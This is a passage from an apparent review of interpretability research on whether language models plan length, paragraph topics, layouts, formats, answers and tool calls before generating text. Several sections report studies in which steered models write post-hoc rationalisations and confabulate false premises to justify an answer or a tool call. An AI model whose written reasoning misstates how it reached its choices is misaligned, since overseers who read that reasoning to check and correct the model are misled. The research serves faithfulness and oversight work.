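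Another test is to compare the text written before the stop with and without steering. If steering only raises the chance of stopping, the landlord letter should begin just as it would without steering and then end sooner, perhaps before it reaches the deadline. If steering changes a plan, the model should fit the complaint and the deadline into less space from the first paragraph. The more direct steps in Lin and colleagues' results hint at a changed plan, although a constant push towards terse writing would also produce them.

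Researchers could also steer the model while holding the end-of-thinking token's score at its unsteered value. If the thinking still got shorter, the steering would have to be acting by changing the other words. The spread of lengths is weaker evidence, because lengths could cluster around a new average either because the model planned a target length or because it stops only once it has written its answer.

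The most direct test is to remove the model's own length signal. For a reasoning model, a researcher could remove the differences between prompts along the difficulty direction and check whether the model still thinks longer on harder problems. If it did, it would have to be setting the length in some other way.

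## Does a model hold an outline of its paragraphs, sections and format?

Length is a single number, but an outline would include the subject and order of a response's parts. Several experiments suggest that the hidden state at a paragraph break carries information about the subject of the next paragraph. The evidence for an outline of a whole document is much weaker, and in many of the experiments, much of what the researchers decode can already be inferred from the prompt.

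### Decoding a paragraph from one position

Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, tried to recover the content of a whole paragraph rather than one chosen property. They asked Google's Gemma 2 9B to write about one topic and then another, and saved its hidden states at every layer at the line break between the two paragraphs. They then gave a fresh copy of the model a prompt containing only a line break, replaced the hidden states there with the saved ones, and let the copy continue writing.

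The final layer's state largely determines the next token, so the transferred states already reveal the paragraph's first token. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also let the model continue from the empty prompt plus the first one or two tokens of the true paragraph. They compared the results using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. Over 1,000 texts, the average distance from the original paragraph was 0.973 with the empty prompt alone, 0.616 with one token revealed, 0.303 with two, and 0.214 with the transferred states.

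The two paragraphs had different topics, so the transferred topic can't simply have been that of the previous paragraph. But the prompt named both topics, and the transfer often captured only part of the second. When the second topic was alternative energy storage, the copy wrote about alternative energy in general.

The 2025 follow-up, ParaScopes, uses more varied text and adds a second decoder. Pochinkov and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write about a million documents from prompts that gave a title, a vague list of topics and an approximate length. One decoder, Continuation ParaScope, repeats the transfer into an empty prompt and lets the model write up to 128 tokens. The other uses SONAR, a pair of networks that convert a passage into a list of 1,024 numbers and back. The researchers trained a linear map to predict SONAR's list for the next paragraph from what the last 12 layers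 add to the residual stream at the break, and SONAR turns the predicted list into text.

The continuation decoder needs no training, but the SONAR decoder was trained on 100,000 paragraphs. With 3,072 numbers in each of Llama's states, its map has about 75 million weights. Even a linear map of that size could learn a lot about which paragraphs tend to follow which kinds of document.

### How much of the paragraph comes back

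The main baseline, "cheat-k", gives the model an empty prompt plus the first *k* tokens of the true paragraph. For a pumpkin soup recipe, cheat-5 reveals an opening bold marker and the words "Simple Recipe for an". The comparison excludes paragraphs in which the revealed tokens would make up more than half the text. The lower limit is a continuation from the empty prompt alone, and the upper limit is the model's rewrite of the paragraph with the whole preceding text available.

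The table gives the average similarity to the original paragraph, where 1 is the maximum, and the share of paragraphs that reached certain levels on a scale applied by GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. A dash marks a figure missing from the study's text.

| Method | Similarity | Same or related subject | Basic details shared | Some supporting facts shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.20 | 4% | – | – |
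| Continuation decoder | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Five tokens revealed | 0.50 | 55% | 55% | 17% |
| SONAR decoder | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Rewritten with full context | 0.82 | 99% | – | 79% |

The SONAR decoder recovers a paragraph's subject well but its facts poorly. For a paragraph about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, it wrote about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne. The continuation decoder often kept a paragraph's form but lost its subject. For the same paragraph, it wrote a conference announcement with blanks for the year, place and field. For a paragraph that began "In conclusion, the concept of meritocracy", it wrote a conclusion about the concept of nothingness.

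Pochinkov and colleagues compare the decoders' performance to a lookahead of five to ten tokens. This describes how much information the state carries, not how far ahead the model looks. Five opening tokens can reveal the subject of a hundred-word paragraph, or almost nothing if they are "In the meantime, startups and". The scores are also noisy. In their LessWrong account, revealing ten tokens gave a slightly lower subject score (51%) than revealing five (55%). Embedding models also tend to give extra weight to the start of a text, which favours any method that gets the opening right.

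A larger problem is that paragraphs in the same document tend to share a subject. A decoder that detected only that a document was about migraines would score well on subject match for every paragraph in it. The researchers don't compare their decoders with a predictor that uses only the prompt or the text so far, or check whether a decoded paragraph resembles the next paragraph more than it resembles others in the same document. The 2024 experiment avoids this problem by changing the topic between paragraphs, but its prompt supplies the new topic.

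### Outlines of whole documents

To look for a plan of the whole document, Pochinkov and colleagues trained a similar linear map to predict the SONAR list for an outline of the document. The map's input was the state at the line break after the prompt, before the model had written anything. A larger Llama model had made the outline, which had four or five points, from the finished document. For comparison, Gemma 3 27B wrote its own outline from the full text.

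The decoded outlines matched the original's subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, and only 24% shared even minimal details with the original. Many were barely readable. An outline about the discovery of the early human species *Homo floresiensis* was decoded as a list about small dinosaurs. The decoded version of another, about student debt, mostly repeated "Increased Expenditure".

The researchers suggest that a model this small either has no outline or doesn't store one in a linearly readable form, and they lean towards the first explanation. The decoder, SONAR, could also be causing the failure, because it comes from translation research and a numbered list of headings may be an unusual input for it. The researchers report that SONAR reproduces ordinary paragraphs with a similarity of 0.94 but give no figure for outlines, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from Llama's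 states.

The modest success in matching subjects is also weak evidence for an outline, because the prompt included the title and a list of topics. A predictor given only the prompt might have matched the subject just as often.

### When the next topic becomes readable

Pochinkov and colleagues also studied where in the network, and at which token, information about the next paragraph appears. They used Gemma 2 9B because the smaller Llama struggled to write about a topic without naming it.

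To find the relevant layers, they asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. They combined the states saved at the paragraph break in the two versions, taking the lower layers from one and the upper layers from the other. Then they checked which subject the continuation decoder wrote about. The first 25 of the model's 42 layers had almost no effect. Layers 25 to 35 had the largest effect, changing the similarity to each subject by 0.15 to 0.25. The final layer added about 0.1, probably because it fixes the first token. The test used only one pair of topics, so it provides little evidence about how the relevant layers vary with the text.

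To test when the next paragraph's content becomes decodable, the researchers used 20 pairs of topics, with instructions not to name either topic in the text. They applied the continuation decoder to each of the ten tokens before the paragraph break, the break and the ten tokens after it. They generated 64 continuations for each position and compared them with the true second paragraph. The average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. In one example, a paragraph about blockchain was followed by one on Mayan architecture, and the decoded text did not resemble the second paragraph until the break.

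They describe the model as relatively myopic and its plans as "just-in-time". The experiment doesn't establish this, because the user fixed the second topic in the prompt, which the model can re-read at every later token. The model may have had no reason to copy Mayan architecture into the states in between while it was writing about blockchain. Even though the topic was absent from those states, the model could still have planned much of the second paragraph while reading the prompt and stored the plan at positions that the researchers didn't examine.

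The decoder also tends to produce the text that comes next. Even if a state in the middle of the blockchain paragraph contained the later topic, the fresh copy would probably finish the sentence about blockchain first, so the comparison would find little resemblance to Mayan architecture. A probe trained at those positions to predict the second topic would be more sensitive.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that the model retrieves the topic when it needs it. They replaced tokens near the end of the first paragraph with a paragraph break. When the break came five tokens early, the decoded text had a similarity of 0.45 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.62 at the true break. The model could therefore bring up the next topic before the planned end of the paragraph. These numbers are rough, because the effect varied a lot from token to token and the 0.62 differs from the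 0.48 in the main experiment.

An experiment could separate retrieval from an earlier plan by blocking attention to the whole prompt from the paragraph break onwards. If the model still wrote about Mayan architecture, the states in the first paragraph must have carried the topic. Another experiment could use a prompt that leaves the later content for the model to decide.

### Content that the prompt leaves open

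Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, collected 500 stories from each of four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, using the open-ended prompt "Write a long story". OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol marked the main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind or feelings, a relationship, or the outside world. An event could have more than one label. In a check on 30 stories, a majority of three human readers accepted 92% of the events.

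At the end of each event, a linear probe predicted the labels of later events. Its score was average precision, which is high when the probe ranks true cases above false ones. A constant guess gets a score roughly equal to the share of true cases. For the next event, the probes scored 0.64 to 0.75, which was 0.19 to 0.28 above the constant guess. In every model, they stayed above it for at least four events ahead.

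The researchers then trained the same kind of predictor on text embeddings of the story so far. For the next event, the hidden states beat both main text-only predictors in all four models, by 0.04 to 0.09. From the second event onwards, they had no reliable advantage over both. The text itself contains clues about later events. For example, a quarrel between two friends makes some of them more likely. Hidden states add information mainly about the next event, which is often close, since events were on average 344 characters apart, or roughly 60 words.

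This is better evidence than ParaScopes provides, because the comparison with the text is explicit and the prompt doesn't specify the plot. But it tests something coarser, since a label such as "changes a relationship" doesn't distinguish a wedding from a betrayal. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model represents a particular plot several events ahead.

Jung and colleagues also steered OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter model, by shifting its states along the direction for relationship events from the last prompt token to the end of the story. At a strength well below the maximum, this raised the share of relationship events by 17 percentage points, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 24 points. A random direction also lowered the share, but the probe's direction had a larger effect both ways. At the highest strength, 7 of 100 stories steered towards relationship events contained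 no events.

The same method failed in Gemma, even though Gemma's states were the easiest to read. Pushing in either direction lowered the share of relationship events and often ruined the text. As with steering for length, the push was applied throughout the response, so it may only have made OLMo more likely to write about relationships in each sentence.

### A layout implied by the prompt

An outline can also be spatial. In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) asked eight language models trained only on text and code to write short programs that draw pictures on a 24-by-24 grid. Before a model wrote any code, a linear probe predicted the share of its attempts that would draw in each of 36 regions of the canvas, which allows for differences between attempts. In all eight models, the probe beat a predictor that used only the prompt's words, explaining on average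 16 percentage points more of the variation.

A probe could achieve this by detecting what a prompt implies to any model, such as that a house on a hill goes above the hill. Nedungadi and colleagues therefore split each layout from two models, GLM-4 32B and Gemma 2 27B, into a part shared with the other seven models and a part specific to that model. The table gives the share of variation that each predictor explained. It also gives the most that any predictor could be expected to explain of the model-specific part, given how consistent each model's drawings were.

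| Model | Shared layout, words only | Shared layout, hidden states | Model-specific part, hidden states | Limit for the model-specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | 29% | 55% | 0.5% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29% | 57% | below 0% | 94% |

The states contain a good deal of information about the layout that the prompt suggests, beyond what the words alone reveal, but apparently none about the model's own way of drawing it. The absence of model-specific information is less certain because the probes had only 145 prompts to learn from, which may be too few to learn a consistent but subtle pattern. The comparison between models is still useful, and the ParaScopes experiments lack one. If any competent model would write the same paragraph next, being able to predict that paragraph doesn't show that this particular model had decided on it.

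The researchers also tested whether the models follow a layout fixed in advance. They cut off a program after its first drawing command, added the model's own next command, and in some runs moved that shape to a place where the original picture was empty. GLM-4 went on to draw more shapes in 85% of cases after the move, compared with 44% without it. For Gemma, the share rose from 2.5% to 41%. This shows that the models respond to the state of the picture, but not whether they follow a fixed layout. The researchers conclude that the models build the picture step by step from the code written so far. However, they also say that a model with a fixed layout should treat the moved shape as an error to correct, and such a model would also draw more, to put the missing shape in the right place.

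### Lists, JSON and other formats

Evidence on format is even weaker, because most of it concerns formats that the user requested. Dong and colleagues' probes for the number of reasoning steps come closest to predicting a response's structure, but their prompts also asked for numbered steps. None of the experiments here tests whether a model has chosen the number or order of its headings before it starts an answer when the user hasn't specified a format.

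Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, looked for directions that correspond to format instructions. They compared pairs of prompts, such as a request for facts about the footballer Lionel Messi with and without a demand for valid JSON, a format for structured data. The average difference between the pre-generation states, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $u$. During generation they changed the state at one layer, at every position, according to

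$$h' = h + (\bar{z} - h \cdot u)\,u$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average value of $h \cdot u$ on prompts that contain the instruction. The formula therefore moves the state to the level typical of prompts that ask for the format, and the shift is smaller if the state is already close.

The experiments covered four models with up to nine billion parameters. When the prompt didn't mention the format, the models met the requirement by accident about 10% of the time, for instance by avoiding commas. Steering raised this to about 30%. With a written instruction alone, compliance was between 60% and 90%, and adding steering noticeably increased it in two of the four models.

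These directions may work one token at a time. The JSON direction raised the scores of tokens such as an opening brace and "json", and the bullet-list direction raised those of bullet characters. Raising these scores at every step could produce a list without any plan for what it contains or where it ends. Steering helped most clearly with requirements that a model can meet locally, such as lowercase text and highlighting, but was unreliable when a response had to end with a particular sentence. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to averaging over prompts that required different sentences, so the direction couldn't specify any one of them.

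A direction can also reflect what a prompt mentions instead of what the response will do. When the researchers built a direction from instructions to avoid a certain word, adding it made that word more likely. To make the word less likely, they had to subtract a direction for including it.

Their results on length are closer to what a changed plan would look like. They built a direction from instructions to be brief and applied it to a request for a film plot involving dreams, a fist fight and a superpower. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, wrote 324 words without steering, and 228, 203, 81 and 23 words as the steering got stronger. The shortest version was a complete sentence that included all three elements, so the model compressed the plot instead of cutting it off. But this is a single example, and a constant push towards terse writing could have the same effect. In some other cases, steering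 made the models repeat themselves or write nonsense, which *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) links to steering at a fixed strength throughout the response.

A model's state before the first word can also indicate whether the model will follow an instruction. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, trained probes to predict this and got AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of instruction. The probes did little better than chance on new types of instruction, and therefore did not capture a general signal of compliance. The study tested instructions about keywords, placeholders and closing phrases, so it is weak evidence about lists, headings or JSON. Steering along the probe's direction improved compliance slightly more than steering along a random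 one.

The most direct evidence about sections comes from *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026). Llama-3.1-8B solved maths problems in sections with headings, and a "Code" heading marked each call to a code-running tool. Steering with a direction built from those sections cut tool calls by 93%. The direction might only have suppressed the heading's text, so the researchers also applied it when the model had to request tools in JSON, without the heading. Tool calls still fell by 64%, and accuracy hardly changed. A direction built from JSON responses transferred much less well, cutting tool calls by only 16% when the model used headings. The heading direction therefore seems to represent something about the kind of section as well as its label. It affects whether the model writes such a section at all, so the experiment doesn't show that the model represents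 in advance where its sections will go.

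## Is the answer settled before the reasoning is written?

Many prompts ask a model to reason in writing before it answers. If the model has already settled on an answer by the end of the prompt, the written steps justify that answer instead of producing it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call this post-hoc reasoning. They tested for it in the models' behavior, by cutting the chain of thought short or adding mistakes to it and checking whether the answer changed. How much the answers depended on the written reasoning varied by task, from hardly at all to heavily.

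In two studies from 2026, researchers read a model's choice from its hidden state before generation, then tried to reverse that choice by steering the model. The choice was easy to read on most tasks, and steering often reversed it. But the researchers steered the models during reasoning, so the results don't show that the early state had settled the choice.

### Reading a yes-or-no answer at the end of the prompt

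*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from the Qwen 2.5 family. The models judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from a few premises, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether an action is socially appropriate. The prompts included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:", so the pre-generation state is the one at the final colon.

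At each layer, the researchers averaged this state over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no}}$$

They scored each new question by the cosine similarity between its state and $w$, with higher values predicting "yes". This difference-of-means probe is built from two averages, so it has little capacity to compute the answer itself. Each cell below gives the probe's AUROC at the best layer and, in brackets, how many percentage points written reasoning added to the model's accuracy.

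| Model | Anachronisms | Logical deduction | Social norms | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (+4) | 0.688 (0) | 0.996 (+3) | 0.924 (+9) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (0) | 0.878 (+24) | 0.996 (−1) | 0.956 (+11) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (−10) | 0.707 (+3) | 0.993 (0) | 0.808 (+8) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (0) | 0.690 (+11) | 0.998 (−1) | 0.903 (+11) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (+12) | 0.778 (+10) | 0.998 (−1) | 0.961 (+7) |

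Cox and colleagues observe that the probe does worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helps most, and infer that models work out those answers while writing. Their results support this only loosely. Reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 9.4 points on sports and 9.7 on logic, yet the probe did much better on sports. Within the logic task, the probe did best on Gemma 2 9B, even though that model gained the most from reasoning. The smallest models were right on logic only 62% to 68% of the time even with reasoning, so their answers may have been too erratic to predict from any early signal.

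The probe predicts the model's answer rather than the correct one. Gemma 2 2B answered 77% of the anachronism questions correctly, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have been wrong about the model's answer on most of the questions the model missed, and would have scored far below 0.997. Because the models sampled their responses, a score this high also means that random choices during the reasoning rarely changed the answer.

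But Cox and colleagues don't compare the probe with a predictor that uses only the question's text. One of their questions describes a man at the battle of Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone, and those words alone are enough to predict the answer. Judgements about actions such as "keeping things clean" may also be easy to predict from vocabulary.

### Deleting and corrupting the reasoning

To check whether the models needed their reasoning, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. Both exceptions were on the sports task, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32%.

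They also had OpenAI's GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. Leaving the answer unstated matters because a model given a finished chain of thought tends to copy any answer written in it, as *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports. The edited reasoning changed 52% to 78% of answers on anachronisms, 18% to 40% on logic, 16% to 54% on sports and 10% to 38% on social norms.

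Answers about anachronisms were among the easiest to read in advance and also the easiest to overturn. The probe predicted them almost perfectly, yet most changed when the reasoning pointed the other way. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning that later reasoning can overturn them. In normal use, the model usually writes reasoning that agrees with its early answer.

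The tests also give different results on logic. Deleting Qwen 2.5 3B's reasoning changed none of its 50 correct answers, although the probe could barely predict the model's answers. The model may work out the answer only when it reaches the words "So the best answer is:", or it may store the answer in a form that a linear probe can't read. Using only correct responses also favours easy questions, for which the model needs its reasoning less.

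### Steering the answer

Cox and colleagues then tried to reverse correct answers by adding a multiple of $w$ to the hidden state at every position after the prompt, in the layer where the probe worked best. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to $w$. Steering along $w$ reversed more than half of the answers, and it reversed more than the random vectors did for every model and task.

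Pushing in random directions also reversed many answers. The flip rate for random directions levelled off at around 50%, because a model that can no longer reason will guess, and a guess on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time. The gap between random and non-random directions was widest in the largest model of each family, because random pushes had less effect on those models. Stronger pushes left many responses without an answer in the required format, so most of the tests had to stop early.

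The method failed on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. The model's final answer was much harder to predict before the reasoning on every task except anachronisms, where the AUROC exceeded 0.9. Even on that task, steering changed barely more answers than steering in a random direction. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models settle their answers mostly in the chain of thought, because their training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers.

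### Invented premises and conclusions that don't follow

When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning often changed too. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, classified these responses by whether the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. Cox and colleagues concentrate on two failures:

- **Confabulation.** The model invents a false premise that supports the new answer. Asked whether the basketball player De'Aaron Fox could plausibly have scored a bicycle kick, a steered model wrote that bicycle kicks are common in basketball and answered yes.
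- **Non-entailment.** The premises are true but the answer doesn't follow. One steered model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stall, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

Many responses had both faults, which the researchers call hallucination, and this became more common as the steering got stronger. In a random sample of 200 classified responses, 108 were hallucinations, 47 confabulations and 40 non-entailments. The proportions were different in Cox's earlier forum post, *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, where 34 of Gemma 2 9B's 69 steered responses about sport were non-entailments and 31 were confabulations.

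Cox and colleagues argue that when a final answer doesn't follow from the written reasoning (non-entailment), the answer has bypassed that reasoning. But they also steered the model while it wrote the answer, and steering towards "no" at that point would produce non-entailment even if the model had not settled on an answer in advance. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering just before the final answer.

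Confabulation is harder to explain this way because steering changed the facts the model wrote on the way to its answer. One possibility raised in the forum post is that steering corrupts the model's beliefs, so that it reasons honestly from false ones. Cox thinks this is unlikely, because a false sentence only seems plausible if the model makes an error that fits it, and the model's errors involved many different sports.

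The direction could also represent plausibility in general rather than the answer to a particular question. When Cox and colleagues converted it into scores over the vocabulary, the top words included "impossible", "inappropriate" and "incompatible". Pushing towards "plausible" at every token could therefore lead the model to call a bicycle kick "common" in basketball because that word is associated with plausibility, even if the model had not settled on an answer.

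*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, reports similar confabulation in three model families. At the end of each option's text, the models seem to represent how correct that option looks. Steering along this signal makes them invent reasoning for the chosen option. The effect was less common on questions that need step-by-step mathematics.

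### Reading a tool call before the thinking

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a different choice, between calling a tool (an external program such as a weather service or a database) and replying without one. They trained linear probes to predict which action two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would take on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL.

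Before the first thinking token, the best probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9 for both models on both sets, and 0.95 in three of the four cases. The tool decision was also easy to decode in GPT-OSS-20B, whose answers to most of Cox and colleagues' questions were not easy to decode. This may be because tool decisions depend more than those answers do on what is already in the prompt.

The AUROC fell sharply about 5% of the way through the thinking, then returned to almost 1 by the end. Dong and colleagues found a similar dip, but theirs may have come from reusing probes trained at other positions. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a new probe for each position, so the choice really was harder to read at that point. They suggest that thinking introduces uncertainty. Another possibility is that the model retrieves the information from the prompt only when it needs it, as it may do with the topic of a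 later paragraph.

The probe's early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the thinking in over 80% of cases. This is far better than chance, but in up to a fifth of cases the thinking ended in a different choice from the one the early state suggested.

### Steering the tool call

Esakkiraja and colleagues built their steering vector as Cox and colleagues did, by subtracting the average pre-generation state before replies without a tool call from the average before tool calls. They added a multiple of this vector both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote the response. The table gives the percentage of 100 held-out decisions that flipped at each of three steering strengths.

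| Model and requests | Strengths | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10, 26, 49 | 16, 38, 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6, 12, 26 | 11, 32, 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10, 9, 11 | 3, 13, 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9, 27, 58 | 29, 52, 79 |

As a control, steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect is specific to the tool direction. The effect is also uneven, since most attempts to steer GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call did not flip its decision.

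In one case the user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. The probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16, and without steering the model explained that it couldn't play music. Under strong steering towards a tool call, the model again noted in its reasoning that the tool only changes the volume, but then concluded that the right response was to set the volume to 100, and did so.

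Steering also tended to make the models think for longer. Esakkiraja and colleagues grouped the results from the strongest steering by model, request set, direction and whether the decision flipped. Average thinking length rose in 13 of the 16 groups, by up to 2.3 times. In one response, the model made the same call to a weather service as it had without steering, but only after a long debate about whether the service accepts states or only cities. Dang and colleagues found that models think longer when their reasoning contradicts their first guess, and steering may create a similar conflict. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report how steering in the unrelated direction affected length, so some of the increase could come from disturbing the model in any direction.

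Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the reasoning with and without steering. Among the flipped decisions that both classified the same way, the reasoning contained invented facts or user intentions in 108 of the 161 cases where steering induced a tool call, but in only 4 of the 88 where it prevented one. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought often rationalises the change. The task itself could explain the difference, though, because a model usually has to make something up to call a tool that doesn't fit the request, but it can decline by asking for more detail.

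Models also rationalise without steering. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trains probes at the same position to predict whether a model's reasoning will justify an answer hinted at in the prompt. These predictions could help people who oversee models by reading their reasoning.

### Does the probe read the choice or the question?

The right action can be clear from the prompt before the model has chosen one. In the "baby Shark" request, for example, the only tool is a volume control. If the model usually responds to each kind of question in the same way, a probe could predict its action just by detecting the kind of question.

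The way the two request sets were built makes this a serious possibility. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) has 3,652 test questions. The right response is a tool call for 1,295 of them, a follow-up question for 1,062 and an admission that the tools can't help for 1,295. In 258 cases, the prompt offers no tools. The tool-call questions come unchanged from an existing set written by people, while a language model rewrote them for the other two categories. A probe could therefore do well partly by distinguishing human from machine writing. BFCL is probably even easier for a probe, because its unsuitable tools often have little to do with the question.

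Neither Cox and colleagues nor Esakkiraja and colleagues report a text-only baseline, but *Why2Speak* (2026) does, for a model that decides whether to act or abstain. Probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, close to the 0.631 from text alone, and reached 0.976 at the end. Researchers find no early answer on several tasks, including this one.

A pre-generation state can also contain information about the right choice that the model doesn't act on. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes to predict whether a model would fail a task without a tool. The probes' AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 in six models, yet the models called tools far too often. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. If a model usually chooses correctly, a probe trained on its choices could be detecting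 either information about the right choice or a decision the model has already made.

A better test would take questions with the same correct action and check whether the probe can predict which ones the model will get wrong. Community models make many errors that could be used for this, since Ross and colleagues found that many call tools when they should ask for more information. The test would still need a text-only baseline, because a model's errors can also be predictable from the wording of the question. A probe placed later, during the reasoning, may detect only the word that the model is about to write, as *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found on some tasks.

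### Where the push acts

Cox and colleagues start their push at the first position after the prompt, so it doesn't change the earlier state that their probe reads. When the push reverses an answer, that state still points to the original one. The experiment shows that the direction matters during the response, but it can't show that the early state decides the outcome.

Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed on the early state, but also on every token of the thinking. Their comparison suggests that the later pushes caused much of the effect, because the same push flipped fewer decisions when Qwen3-4B responded with its thinking turned off. The table gives the percentages at the highest strength.

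| Requests and direction | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, call prevented | 49 | 18 |
| When2Call, call induced | 62 | 29 |
| BFCL, call prevented | 26 | 20 |
| BFCL, call induced | 53 | 27 |

The model was easier to steer when it thought before acting, probably because steering affected each sentence and the model then built on what it had written. If the state at the end of the prompt settled the choice, steering that state should work at least as well when the model acts immediately. The steering vector may also fit the model's states less well when thinking is off, which would exaggerate the difference.

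Large pushes may also put the model in states that no ordinary prompt would produce. A strength of 1 moves a state by the average difference between the two groups, which is roughly how far apart they are naturally. Esakkiraja and colleagues used strengths of 4 to 30, and at 4 they flipped at most 16% of decisions.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, steered much more precisely. They collected pairs of coding requests that differed by a single verb, such as "write" or "discuss", which determined whether Qwen3-8B called a tool. They then added the average difference in the model's activations between the two kinds of request, at one layer and only at the last position of the prompt. This made the model call the tool on all 200 held-out "discuss"-type requests. Subtracting the difference stopped every call on the "write"-type requests.

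The same vector also worked in long multi-step tasks that weren't used to build it. It induced calls on 70% of turns where the model would have replied in text, and prevented 37% of the calls the model would have made. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

This is strong evidence that the pre-generation state controls the choice. But thinking was off, so the choice was the next token, and the result doesn't show whether an early choice would hold through several hundred tokens of reasoning. Repeating the single edit with thinking on would test this directly, ideally with the same opening words in both runs.

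Changing only the opening words of a response can change whether a model calls a tool. Sun and colleagues used their probe's prediction to choose an opening sentence for the model's response, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". This reduced tool calls by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 points, although the sentence had less effect on the Llama models.

### The same prompt with different outcomes

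Sampling many responses to the same prompt can also test whether the answer is settled in advance, without steering. Every run starts from the same pre-generation state, so if the runs end in different answers, that state can't have determined the answer, however well a probe predicts the most common one.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applies this idea to harmful requests. When the researchers fixed a particular chain of thought, the model varied much less in whether it refused or complied. They conclude that reasoning models don't make this decision entirely before they start to reason.

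Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. It recommended driving in ten responses, nine of them with thinking turned on, so its reasoning occasionally led to the right answer.

Jo also used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Just before the recommendation, this second model read the state as "walk" in 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated prompts. The 15 included five of the six responses that went on to say "drive", which Jo interprets as an early lean that the reasoning sometimes overrides. That interpretation is doubtful because the model being read was about to write "drive", so the reading may reflect something other than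 its choice. At the start of the response, the reading was "walk" in only 6 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk".

Some choices also seem to be more firmly settled than others. In all eight of Esakkiraja and colleagues' comparisons at the highest steering strength, the unsteered model had thought longer, on average, about the decisions that steering flipped than about those it didn't. On When2Call, for example, Qwen3-4B had used an average of 420 thinking tokens on the requests where steering induced a tool call, and 158 on those where it failed to. The early state may nearly settle the easy decisions and leave the harder ones more open to change by what the model writes.

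## How far ahead do the plans reach?

The horizon of a probe is how many tokens or steps ahead it can predict some property of the coming text. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, make the strongest case that horizons are short. They conclude that hidden states during reasoning mainly support the next step and contain no precise plan for the steps after it. Other researchers have predicted answers, lengths and paragraph subjects from much further ahead. Much of this conflict arises because the studies test different properties, some of which the model may have been able to work out just by reading the prompt.

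### A probe for every token of the reasoning

Xu and colleagues trained a probe called Tele-Lens on hidden states from all parts of the chain of thought. At a given layer it computes

$$\tilde{h} = \text{GeLU}\bigl((h + e_\delta)\,A\bigr)\,B \qquad\qquad p = \text{softmax}(\tilde{h}\,L)$$

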